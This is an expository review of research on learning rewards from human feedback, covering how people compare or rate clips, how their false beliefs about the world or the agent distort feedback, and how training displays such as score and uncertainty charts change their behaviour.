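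The opposite mistake can happen when a user picks A by adding up the points within each clip, but the learner assumes the user is judging by regret. If the learner keeps the other points fixed, it infers that a coin is worth more than 3 points, because only then would two coins justify a detour of six moves. Both robots learn something false, even though the two users want the same thing and answer honestly.

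Such mistakes don't always produce a bad agent. A more flexible reward model could explain the choice of B by giving points for moving towards the goal. The user doesn't value the movement itself, but a robot that collects these points still goes the right way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a learner can end up with this kind of substitute reward when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. The learned reward then scores each move by how it compares with the best one available, much like the advantage in COACH.

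Partial return can also fail when people follow it perfectly. If two clips have the same length, adding 2 points to every step raises both totals equally and doesn't change any prediction. The answers therefore fit rewards of +1 and −1 per move equally well. But +1 per move creates a positive circuit, like the ones in Knox and Stone's grid. With a discount factor of 0.999, wandering forever is worth 1,000 points and going straight to the goal is worth about 60. The software can rule out this reward only if some clips stop early when the robot reaches an end point, which makes the two clips being compared differ in length.

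### Changing how people answer

A designer can look for a preference model that better fits people's choices, or help people choose in ways that match an existing model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach. Participants first learned a delivery game on a grid, with points like those in the example and extra hazards, such as a sheep that ended the game and deducted 50 points. They then compared clips, most of them three moves long. Because everyone had learned the same points, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of each clip and check which rule people's choices fitted.

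They tried three ways of influencing the answers:

- **Display.** The screen showed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. A real tool couldn't do this, because it would need to know the reward it was trying to learn.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities. They practised on 18 pairs of clips, getting feedback on the last 12, and then judged new clips by the same rule.
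- **Rewording.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

One follow-up experiment tested training with a new game, and another tested rewording in a game that involved chance. The percentages in the table show how often people chose the clip that the target rule ranked higher, first in the comparison group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

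| Method | Target rule | People (influenced / comparison) | Choices that fit the rule | Significant shift? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Better |
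| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| Rewording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
| Rewording, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

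For the last column, the researchers learned rewards from different numbers of answers. They counted how often the resulting policy got at least 90% of the way from random play to the best possible score. They compared the results by looking at graphs, without a significance test, so this column is weaker evidence than the one before it.

Nobody tried to influence how people in the comparison groups answered. In all four experiments without chance, their choices fitted regret better than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Most algorithms nevertheless assume partial return, partly because it is simpler to calculate.

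Training moved people's choices towards both rules, but the researchers also changed the question. People trained in partial return were asked which path had "the highest score so far", while the comparison group was asked which path they preferred. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the shift came from the training and how much from the more direct question.

People trained in partial return followed the rule much more closely, yet the software learned worse rewards from their answers. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards. The likely cause is the problem with clips of equal length, since only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. When the researchers added 50 artificial answers about clips that ended early at the goal, the learned rewards improved.

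Training also carried over only partly to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth and most of the point values were different. People trained in partial return kept using that rule, but the choices of those trained in regret matched regret no better than the comparison group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. The regret group did find it significantly harder to concentrate, but rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7. There was also less room for improvement, because the comparison group's choices already matched regret 72.9% of the time, close to the 75.4% that people reached in the original game after training.

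Rewording the question would be the easiest change for a tool to make, but only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect in the intended direction. The paper's summary describes the effect of the question about decision-making as in the intended direction but not significant, although the share of choices consistent with regret fell slightly.

In the game with chance, the robot could enter a tunnel that sent it to a random place, so entering could be a good decision that turned out badly. Under the regret model, people compare the robot's decisions, while under a third preference model, change in expected return, they compare its prospects after the outcome. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to answer according to the third model. The question had no significant effect on how well their answers fitted that model, but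 it moved them significantly towards regret. Designers would have to test their questions, because a plausible wording may have an effect they don't intend.

All the experiments except the one with the display had nine or ten people per group. The significance tests treated each choice as separate evidence, although each person made about 50, so a few people's habits could have influenced the results. The researchers also excluded many participants who didn't understand the game or weren't paying attention (19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment), but a household tool would have to work for these people too. In the training experiment, they removed nine of the 19 people who learned partial return but only one of the 11 who learned regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

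### What people want and how they answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express their wishes but not the wishes themselves. Their experiments support the first part. After training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. Those who learned partial return still followed it in about three-quarters of their choices, so people can answer by a rule without fully accepting it.

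The experiments can't show whether training users to compare clips would change what they want, because the researchers gave participants a goal defined by points. Users with their own goal have no official score to consult. If the tool marks some of their practice answers as wrong, they may learn how to answer without changing their minds, or they may start to believe that the other clip is better. The second seems more likely for users like the sound designers in the Co-Explorer study, who formed part of their aim while they worked.

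The rule householders follow when judging clips affects which clips the software needs, even if their wishes don't change. Suppose a householder compares two clips of a tidying robot. In the first, the robot puts away more toys but passes close to a sleeping cat. In the second, it puts away fewer toys and goes round the cat. The cat stays asleep in both. A householder trained to judge only what happened should choose the first clip, and the software then needs another clip, in which the cat wakes up, to learn that waking it is bad. A householder who judges the robot's decisions can choose the second clip straight away, although this relies on knowing what is likely to wake the cat.

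Answers from people who haven't been taught how to compare clips also reflect more than their wishes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system. A question such as "Which do you prefer?" lets people choose their own rule, which the software must then infer. Telling users how the software will interpret their answers seems better than leaving the rule unstated, as long as users can also say when they disagree with it.

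### Comparing whole groups

Comparing two clips at a time is simple but slow, and the user can't choose what to compare. The dashboard in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows all recent clips at once, arranged in a ring so that similar behaviours are close together. The user clicks on a section of the ring to select a group, selects a second group, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons that would help the reward model, and coloured lines mark the ones the user has already made.

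The software turns each answer into several comparisons between single clips. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, it creates eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The researchers also tried all 40 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Being able to choose clips matters because an agent can learn the wrong behaviour from obvious comparisons. If someone training a robot to walk only says that standing is better than lying on the floor, the robot learns to stand still. The user also has to find less obvious pairs, such as one in which crawling forward is better than lying still.

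The ten participants, all experienced in reinforcement learning, spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each interface to train a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. The average reward was 1,043 with the dashboard and 648 with ordinary comparisons. The researchers don't claim that the difference is statistically significant, because the sample was small. People also produced 86.7% more recorded comparisons with the dashboard, though this overstates how much more judging they did, since one decision about two groups could add several comparisons. Judged by the true reward, 10.8% of the comparisons made with the dashboard were wrong, against 12.8% with the ordinary interface.

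Participants rated the dashboard as more efficient and useful than the ordinary interface, but harder to use. The person who trained the best robot found the ordinary interface less mentally demanding. The researchers recommend the dashboard for users who can concentrate and are properly trained, which is a lot to expect of people using a household product.

### Rating one clip at a time

Comparing two clips shows which one a person prefers, but not whether both are bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), White, Wu and colleagues therefore had people rate clips one at a time, for instance as bad, neutral or good. Some people are stricter than others, so the software has to work out where each user draws the line between ratings. If a user has rated 70 clips as bad and 30 as good, the software ranks all 100 from lowest to highest predicted return and sets the boundary between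 the 70th and the 71st. It then adjusts the reward model so that the clips the user rated good end up above the boundary.

White and colleagues tested both methods with 20 people who had no prior knowledge of the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of a simulated robot and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. Seven people trained the robot to run, seven trained it to swim, and six tried to teach it a backflip.

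Ratings did about as well as comparisons for running and better for swimming, but one person's ratings produced a running robot that ended with a reward below −10, while every other run ended above zero. White and colleagues also found that ratings did better among the three best trainers for each task. This is weak evidence because they chose people by their results, and a product also has to work for the person whose robot ended below −10. For the backflip, the researchers watched the best robot from each method and preferred the one trained with ratings, but no outside judges checked their opinion.

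Participants gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. Each comparison involves two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing, about 17. Still, they found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, and felt they did better with ratings. They were evenly split on which method they liked more.

The study may even have underestimated how well ratings work, because participants could choose only between two levels. When one of the researchers tried different scales on the running task, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. With eight, it was hard to give each level a clear meaning.

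Ratings, like the button presses in TAMER, can conflict with one another if users raise their standards as the robot improves. A choice between two clips doesn't depend on how high the user's standards are. White and colleagues mention inconsistent ratings as an open problem and suggest using ratings first for a quick overview, then comparisons for finer distinctions.

### An agent for each user

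In most of these studies, the researchers chose the goal and measured how well the robot reached it. In *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025), Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues instead trained a separate agent on each user's taste and asked whether people liked the result. The agent adjusted a website's layout, text size, colours, menus and amount of detail. The participants were 33 master's students in computer science, 15 of whom worked as software developers.

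Each student compared four-second clips of a website changing its appearance until the software could rank all 64 clips, which took an average of 253 answers per person. The software used these answers to train a personal reward model, which it combined with a general model of what keeps people engaged, based on data from 25 other users. The students then tried to plan a trip on one website and choose online courses on another. Only one of the two sites adapted to them.

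Students reported being clearly more satisfied and slightly more engaged with the adaptive site than with the fixed one. Average satisfaction was 6.90 out of 10 compared with 5.93 (p < 0.001), and average engagement was 3.41 out of 5 compared with 3.18 (p = 0.016). The study didn't measure whether students found a better trip or finished sooner.

The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from the students' comparisons. The adaptive site differed from the fixed one in three ways: it changed, it used the general model, and it used the student's own answers. The students could presumably also see which site was adapting, and after making hundreds of comparisons they may have wanted it to do well. In an earlier study by the same team, agents trained on an experimenter's taste made no significant difference to satisfaction or engagement. This suggests personal answers matter, but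 the evidence comes from comparing two separate experiments. A better test would give some students an agent trained on another student's answers, without telling them whose answers were used.

### When a program plays the user

Studies in this area often replace people with programs called simulated labellers. The simplest kind, which Christiano and colleagues used alongside real people, looks up the true reward and always chooses the clip with the higher total. White and colleagues based their simulations on B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021. According to White's team, B-Pref's software accepted only synthetic feedback, so anyone who wanted to test it with people had to build an interface first.

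Simulated labellers save effort, but they can make a method look better than it would be with people. A program that always picks the higher partial return fits the usual preference model 100% of the time, while in the delivery and spaceship games, people without special help fitted it 49% to 60% of the time. Researchers can't use such a program to find out whether an algorithm misinterprets people's choices, because the program follows the rule that the algorithm assumes.

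Simulations usually measure feedback by the number of questions answered, so they treat 1,000 ratings and 1,000 comparisons as equal effort. At the speeds that White and colleagues measured, a person would take about 71 minutes to give the ratings and 115 minutes to make the comparisons. Simulation results also differ on how many rating levels to offer. Five or six worked best for a simulated walker, and two or three for a four-legged robot, but these simulations leave out the work a person does in deciding what each level means.

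Simulated users can also have information that real users lack. The abstract of the groupwise dashboard paper reports a 69% improvement, measured with simulated users. The program that simulated a person exploring the dashboard chose its groups by looking up the true rewards, on the grounds that a person could see which behaviours were better. The dashboard's advantage over ordinary comparisons was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078) when the researchers limited both methods to the same number of comparisons.

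People can also give more useful feedback than a simulated user that only reports the true reward. Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, agents trained on human choices outperformed agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that people may give credit for useful progress that the true reward ignores.

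## When the user is wrong about the world or the agent

A user's feedback depends on both what they want and what they expect to happen. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) give the example of a robot vacuum that can get stuck on hardwood floors. It cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. The owner doesn't know the robot can get stuck there, so they give it a low rating, although a better-informed owner would have given it a high one.

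Most learning methods interpret feedback as if the user and the agent agreed on what each action does. When the user is mistaken about this, the algorithm can only treat the feedback as random error or as evidence that the user wants something different.

### One wish, two beliefs

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied this problem with a game in which an elf crosses a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The elf loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole, and gains 10 for reaching the cookie. It never slips on firm ground, but on slippery ground it has a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole whenever it is on a tile beside one, so it loses about 33 points on average for each of these tiles it crosses.

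Suppose that the direct path takes 11 steps and has one edge tile, while a detour takes 17 steps and has none. Leaving out discounting and the cookie, which is at the end of both paths, the two paths are worth:

| What the user believes | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| The ground is firm | −11 | −17 |
| The ground is slippery | −11 − 33 = −44 | −17 |

Both users want the elf to reach the cookie quickly without falling, but they choose different paths. The user who expects slipping would accept up to 33 extra steps to avoid the edge tile. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the elf loses only 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 points even if it walks forever, so this user would rather the elf give up on the cookie than step onto an edge tile directly ahead.

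Now suppose the ground is actually firm and the algorithm assumes the user knows this. If each step subtracts 1 point, the detour makes sense only if the edge tile itself subtracts more than 6. The algorithm therefore infers that the user dislikes edges. If its reward model has no term for edges, it can fit the choice only by giving steps a positive value, as if the user liked long paths.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the ground is slippery but the user thinks it is firm, the user picks the direct path. An algorithm that knows about the slipping and calls the cost of a fall F then infers that

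11 + F/3 < 17, so F < 18

The user would put that penalty at 100. An elf trained on the learned reward will accept a one-in-three chance of falling if it saves six steps.

### What 211 people did

To test whether beliefs about the ground change people's feedback, Shaheen and colleagues showed 211 people the elf's world both as dry grass and as ice, then randomly assigned each person to one version. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path beside the holes and drew a path of their own. The researchers then sent some of them, again chosen at random, a message that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, and sent the others a message that the ground was extremely slippery and the elf could fall. Neither message included instructions on which path to choose.

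Participants rated the risk again and played three games in random order. In one, they chose between two paths. In another, they corrected a path by dragging points on it. In the third, they placed obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan a new route. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting paths matched the best paths for slippery ground rather than firm ground.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the message's effect on feedback passed through participants' beliefs. The effects in the table, in standard deviations, compare the firm-ground message with the slippery one.

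| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on expected slipping | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of expected slipping on caution in feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Effect of the message through beliefs (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Remaining effect of the message | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The last two rows add up to a total effect of about one standard deviation in both worlds, which is large. Beliefs account for about 56% of that effect on grass and 33% on ice.

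Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, there is good evidence that the messages changed the feedback. It is less certain how much of that change came from people's beliefs about slipping. A generally cautious person might both expect more slipping and prefer detours, although the ratings and drawings collected before the message help account for this. The part of the effect that the belief ratings don't explain could mean that a single rating didn't fully capture what people believed. The slippery message also called the edges dangerous, so some people may have done what they thought the researchers wanted.

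The effect didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so a designer can't expect to solve the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections or a stop button. It also didn't differ significantly between grass and ice, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.641 to 0.102, so the true difference could be large.

About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and nearly all were affiliated with one university. About 71% had little familiarity with AI or reinforcement learning, so they were closer to a tool's intended users than the experts in many studies. The participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they had no chance to discover a mistake. The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the false beliefs would harm an agent.

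Gong and Zhang learned rewards from people's ratings in a study where a coffee robot's appearance misled people about what it could do. They report that methods which ignored these false beliefs could learn the opposite of what people preferred. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated users who demonstrated a task while underestimating how often the agent would move in an unintended direction. The results suggest that the error in the learned reward depends mainly on how much the false belief changes the user's behaviour. For example, a householder who wrongly thinks the hallway is slippery would cause little error if the hallway is the robot's only way to the kitchen, because they would demonstrate the same route anyway.

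### Beliefs about the agent's abilities

A user can also understand the world but be wrong about how well the agent will act in it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. If the user prefers a clip of the cliff road because they expect excellent driving, the trained car may go over the edge if it turns out to be a mediocre driver.

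In the regret model of clip comparisons, people judge each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the one the user imagines. In their simplest example, a safe move earns nothing, while a risky move leads to a state where the agent can win or lose. The risky move is worth making only if the agent would then choose correctly more than half the time.

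They also prove a limit on the damage in a simple setting with one-step clips, no random errors in the answers and a separate table entry for each action. If the user misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent can lose up to 10 points from a misjudgement of 1 point.

In simulations, agents crossed a small grid with two cliff cells. Each agent had a noise level, which was the fraction of the time it acted at random. Simulated users compared recorded paths while assuming a noise level that could be right or wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

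| Noise the user assumed | Agent's noise 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption about the agent gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent with a noise level of 0.1, where users did better by assuming it was perfect. At least in this grid, underestimating an agent did more harm than overestimating it. Users who assumed the agent was perfect lost about 0.4 points when its noise level was 0.3 and 1.1 points when it was 0.5, while users who underestimated a perfect agent lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points.

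Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their choices. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car handling traffic well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After removing people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the researchers analysed responses from 138 of the 259 participants.

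People who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and a crash might make people more careful whatever they think of the car. But written comments collected after the videos suggested that the crash lowered people's opinion of the car's skills.

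### Telling beliefs from wants

If false beliefs distort feedback, an algorithm could try to learn the user's beliefs and wants together. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they reason. Even if the software knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, any reward function can explain it, given a suitable account of how the person turns wants into actions. A user who sends the elf on a detour could fit any of these descriptions:

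- The user wants a quick, safe trip and thinks the ground is slippery.
- The user dislikes edges and thinks the ground is firm.
- The user wants the elf to fall, but always chooses the action least likely to achieve it.

More feedback of the same kind doesn't rule out any of these descriptions. Preferring the simplest one doesn't either, because reversing both the goal and the reasoning, as in the last description, adds almost no length. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity is only partly formal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language used to write it. A person would dismiss the last description immediately, but only by relying on assumptions about people that the software doesn't have unless a designer supplies them.

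One useful assumption is that the user's goal is known for a few practice tasks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, asked 12 people to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags. Because the software was given each player's intended landing site, it could use their mistakes as evidence of how they thought the controls worked. This required several landing sites, because with only one, a player's actions would also fit the absurd belief that every button leads straight to the flags.

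People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The software used an estimate of this difference to work out where a player expected each action to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. The rate of successful landings rose significantly, and players crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

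The help clearly worked, but the players may not have held a false belief. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may understand a system and still be unable to plan quickly enough to control it. The difference hardly matters for correcting a player's steering, but it matters more if a tool uses the estimated belief to interpret later feedback, when the user may have plenty of time to think.

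In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) also make an assumption about how users compare clips. They assume that users judge each clip by the total reward within it plus a separate estimate of how promising its endpoint is. A false belief about what would happen next can then affect that estimate instead of distorting the learned reward. In simulations, two users wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, but one thought the robot could leave one side and reappear on the other. The method learned the same reward from both users.

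It needed about 15,000 choices to do this accurately in a grid of 25 cells, far more than a householder would make. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the user's beliefs about what came next cancelled out. Matching the endpoints wouldn't solve the elf's problem, because both of its paths already end at the cookie and the users disagree about the risk along the way.

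### A stated reward as a clue to expectations

The same problem arises when users write the reward themselves. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a stated reward as evidence of what the user expected the robot to do. Each expectation limits how often the robot visits certain states. For example, a user may expect it never to enter one room and to reach another at least once. A reward is misspecified if a policy that maximizes it in the real world breaks any of these expectations.

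In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor has confused the two switches. Any reward that makes the robot press the right switch will look wrong to the supervisor, so Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a single "true" reward may not exist. But their proof depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward it for reaching the safe state, the same reward would be correct whichever switch led there. This is a good reason for tools to let users reward outcomes.

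Rewarding outcomes doesn't cover everything, because people rarely mention what they think is impossible. Someone who doesn't know that a robot can jump onto the table won't forbid it. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm tries to find such omissions:

1. It takes the user's reward and the user's picture of the world, and works out which policies the user would consider best.
2. It lists the states that none of these policies visit, since the user may want the robot to avoid them.
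3. It lists the states that all of these policies visit, since the user may be counting on the robot to reach them.
4. It looks for a policy that satisfies both lists in the real world.
5. If there isn't one, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, for instance "Do I need to avoid this?", and tries again with the answers.

In five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the world. A simplified version of an earlier method, which couldn't ask questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new algorithm never chose a policy that broke any, but the test guaranteed this by giving it a simulated user who always answered correctly. The algorithm also started with a complete description of the user's false beliefs, which a real tool would first have to obtain.

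*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that requirement by using a set of pictures of the world that the user might have. In its example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and see the city centre, but doesn't ask for either because both seem unavoidable. The software looks for places the tourist would have to pass in any of the possible pictures, and asks about them only if it can't include them all. In three of four simulated worlds with 64 cells, it needed about 3 questions, compared with about 12 when it asked about every such place. Tulli and colleagues hadn't yet tested it with people.

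### Correcting the user, or asking

When the designer knows the facts, the simplest remedy is to tell the user. A few sentences changed what people expected in the elf experiment, though a false message would presumably have worked as well. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling users about an agent's known limitations and showing them clips of its current behaviour. They warn that the clips must be representative, because hiding failures would manipulate the answers.

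Clips of current behaviour could still mislead people. A half-trained robot looks clumsier than the finished one will be, so users may expect too little of it, and users in the grid simulations did the most damage when they made that mistake. Watching clips also can't correct a belief that stops the user from seeing the evidence against it. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may never let the robot try the action that would prove it safe.

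Even an accurate message can confuse people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the screen told participants that a robot arm was uncertain about its distance to a laptop. Some took this as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance and moved the arm closer than they otherwise would have. Others tried to keep it as far away as possible. The demonstrated distances varied about twice as much as without guidance.

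A tool can also ask users what they expect. In the elf experiment, people answered one question about the risk of each path, and their ratings helped to predict their feedback. If a householder rejects a route past the stairs, the tool could ask what they think would happen there. "It might fall" is a belief that the designer can check, while "I don't want it near the stairs" may be a preference. A householder who gives the second answer might still be worried about a fall, so the tool would also have to ask why.

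Asking has another advantage over correcting, because the user may be right and the robot wrong. *RENEW* (2026) uses people's judgements to repair an agent's model of the world. People asked which of two imagined clips they prefer may choose one in which the robot passes through a wall, because it arrives sooner, but they would reject that clip if asked which is physically plausible. This works for walls because nearly everyone knows they are solid. With the elf's ground, the same question would teach the agent whatever the user believed, so the tool would need to test a disputed answer before accepting it.

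## What the tool shows about training

Much of what users know about an agent comes from what the tool shows them. Some tools show only the agent's current behaviour, while others add charts of its score, its uncertainty or its rank among other people's agents. Users can act on what they see, so each display can change how they train the agent as well as what they know about it.

| Display | Example for a tidying robot | What the user might do |
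|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | A live view or a video | Judge or correct what the robot does |
| Score history | Toys put away in each session | Decide whether to continue training |
| Uncertainty | How unfamiliar the present situation is | Give feedback where the robot has had little |
| Reward components | Points for toys and penalties for disturbing people, on separate charts | Change the weight of one of them |
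| Comparison | The robot's rank among the neighbours' robots | Train for longer to move up |

Controlled experiments have tested score histories, uncertainty displays and leaderboards. There is less evidence about showing reward components separately.

### A score chart and an uncertainty chart

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues asked people to train a Tetris-playing agent over the internet. Li, Whiteson and colleagues analysed the same experiment further in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015). The agent used TAMER, so it learned to predict how the trainer would judge each placement of a piece. The 70 people who signed up were aged 19 to 63, and at least eight couldn't program. The researchers analysed data from 51 of them, excluding those who never started or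 who trained several agents by mistake.

Participants could train their agent as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw a similar-looking chart of the agent's uncertainty, with a bar for each piece. The researchers expected both charts to draw more feedback and produce better agents.

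They calculated the uncertainty as

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current game state to the three most similar states in which the trainer has already given feedback. The distances depend on 46 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes.

Suppose the three distances are 10, 14 and 18. The uncertainty is 5.5 + 4.2 + 2.7 = 12.4. If the trainer presses a key, the current state is added to the list at a distance of 0, so the three nearest distances become 0, 10 and 14. The uncertainty falls to 0 + 3.0 + 2.1 = 5.1.

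The bar drops by more than half whether the trainer presses "good" or "bad", and whether or not the judgement is right. It measures how much of the game the feedback has covered, not how well the agent plays. The learning algorithm didn't use the number, so the chart could affect the agent only by changing what the trainer did.

| | Game only | Score chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | – | 220% more | 128% more |
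| Pieces placed during training | – | 565% more | 274% more |
| Key presses | – | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

With either chart, people trained for longer and gave more feedback. These differences were all statistically significant except the one in the number of pieces placed with the uncertainty chart (p = 0.076).

Judging by the averages, people with the score chart pressed a feedback key about 60% less often per piece than people who saw only the game, and people with the uncertainty chart pressed one about 30% more often.

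The effect on the agents is much less certain. Agents trained with the score chart cleared 34% more lines than those trained without a chart, and agents trained with the uncertainty chart cleared 30% fewer, but chance could easily explain either difference (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). Li and colleagues point out that the score group was ahead and the uncertainty group behind at every stage of training, but this adds little evidence because each stage measured the same few agents. The experiment gives good evidence that more feedback doesn't guarantee a better agent, but only weak evidence that an uncertainty chart makes agents worse.

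### Working to lower the bar

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the management saying "you get what you measure". People who saw the score tried to raise it, and people who saw the uncertainty tried to lower it, even when this didn't improve the agent's play.

To test this, the researchers looked at which board positions people gave feedback on. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways the positions differ. The largest difference was in the height of the stack and the number of holes. The next was in the stack's shape, from high in the middle to high at the sides. After about 300 pieces, people with the uncertainty chart were giving feedback on a wider range of shapes than the other groups, including many stacks that were high in the middle. People whose feedback was more focused had better agents.

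The researchers then simulated distracted trainers. They took the recorded feedback of the people who had seen only the game and, at each moment when those people had pressed nothing, added a random "good" or "bad" with a fixed probability. They then trained a new agent on the result. With a probability of 25%, the new agents ended up with about the same average uncertainty and performance as the agents trained by people who had seen the uncertainty chart.

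This shows that careless presses could explain the poor results, but not that people actually pressed carelessly. The researchers tried six probabilities and chose the best fit, but even that didn't fit throughout. A probability of 25% matched the agents' uncertainty for the first 400 pieces, while 50% matched it better afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that people became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving, which is plausible because they then had little left to do.

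Honest feedback could also have caused the damage. The 2013 paper suggested that judging unusual positions might be useless or harmful in itself. Because each judgement also affects a TAMER agent's estimates for other placements, even a correct judgement about a strange stack could make the estimates for ordinary stacks worse. If people press carelessly, the chart should stop rewarding every press, but if they honestly judge positions that don't help training, it should direct them to the situations that matter for the task.

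An agent can show its uncertainty without displaying a number that users can lower. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which the agent used its gaze to show its uncertainty and its possible next actions. People gave less unnecessary guidance, although the agent didn't learn any better.

### An agent that plays worse when feedback stops

A designer can also use the agent's behaviour to get the user's attention. Knox, Glass and colleagues tried this in *How humans teach agents* (2012) with 79 students who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. For 19 students, the agent always chose the move it predicted the student would like best. For another 30, it became more likely to choose a bad move when the student's feedback grew sparse. For the last 30, it made deliberate mistakes at times set by another student's feedback, so that the researchers could separate the effect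 of the mistakes from that of their timing.

Knox and colleagues expected the agents that reacted to sparse feedback to receive the most feedback and learn best. Instead, the agents that always tried their best move learned to play significantly better than both other groups (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The researchers tested all the agents with the deliberate mistakes switched off, so the difference in play reflects what the agents had learned.

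The trick didn't clearly draw more feedback either. Across all the students, the groups didn't differ significantly in how much feedback they gave. The researchers then removed unsuccessful trainers and anyone matched with them, which left 36 students. In this smaller group, the reacting agents received somewhat more feedback than the agents that always played their best (p < 0.1). The paper's conclusion that lower-quality play increases feedback is based on this smaller group.

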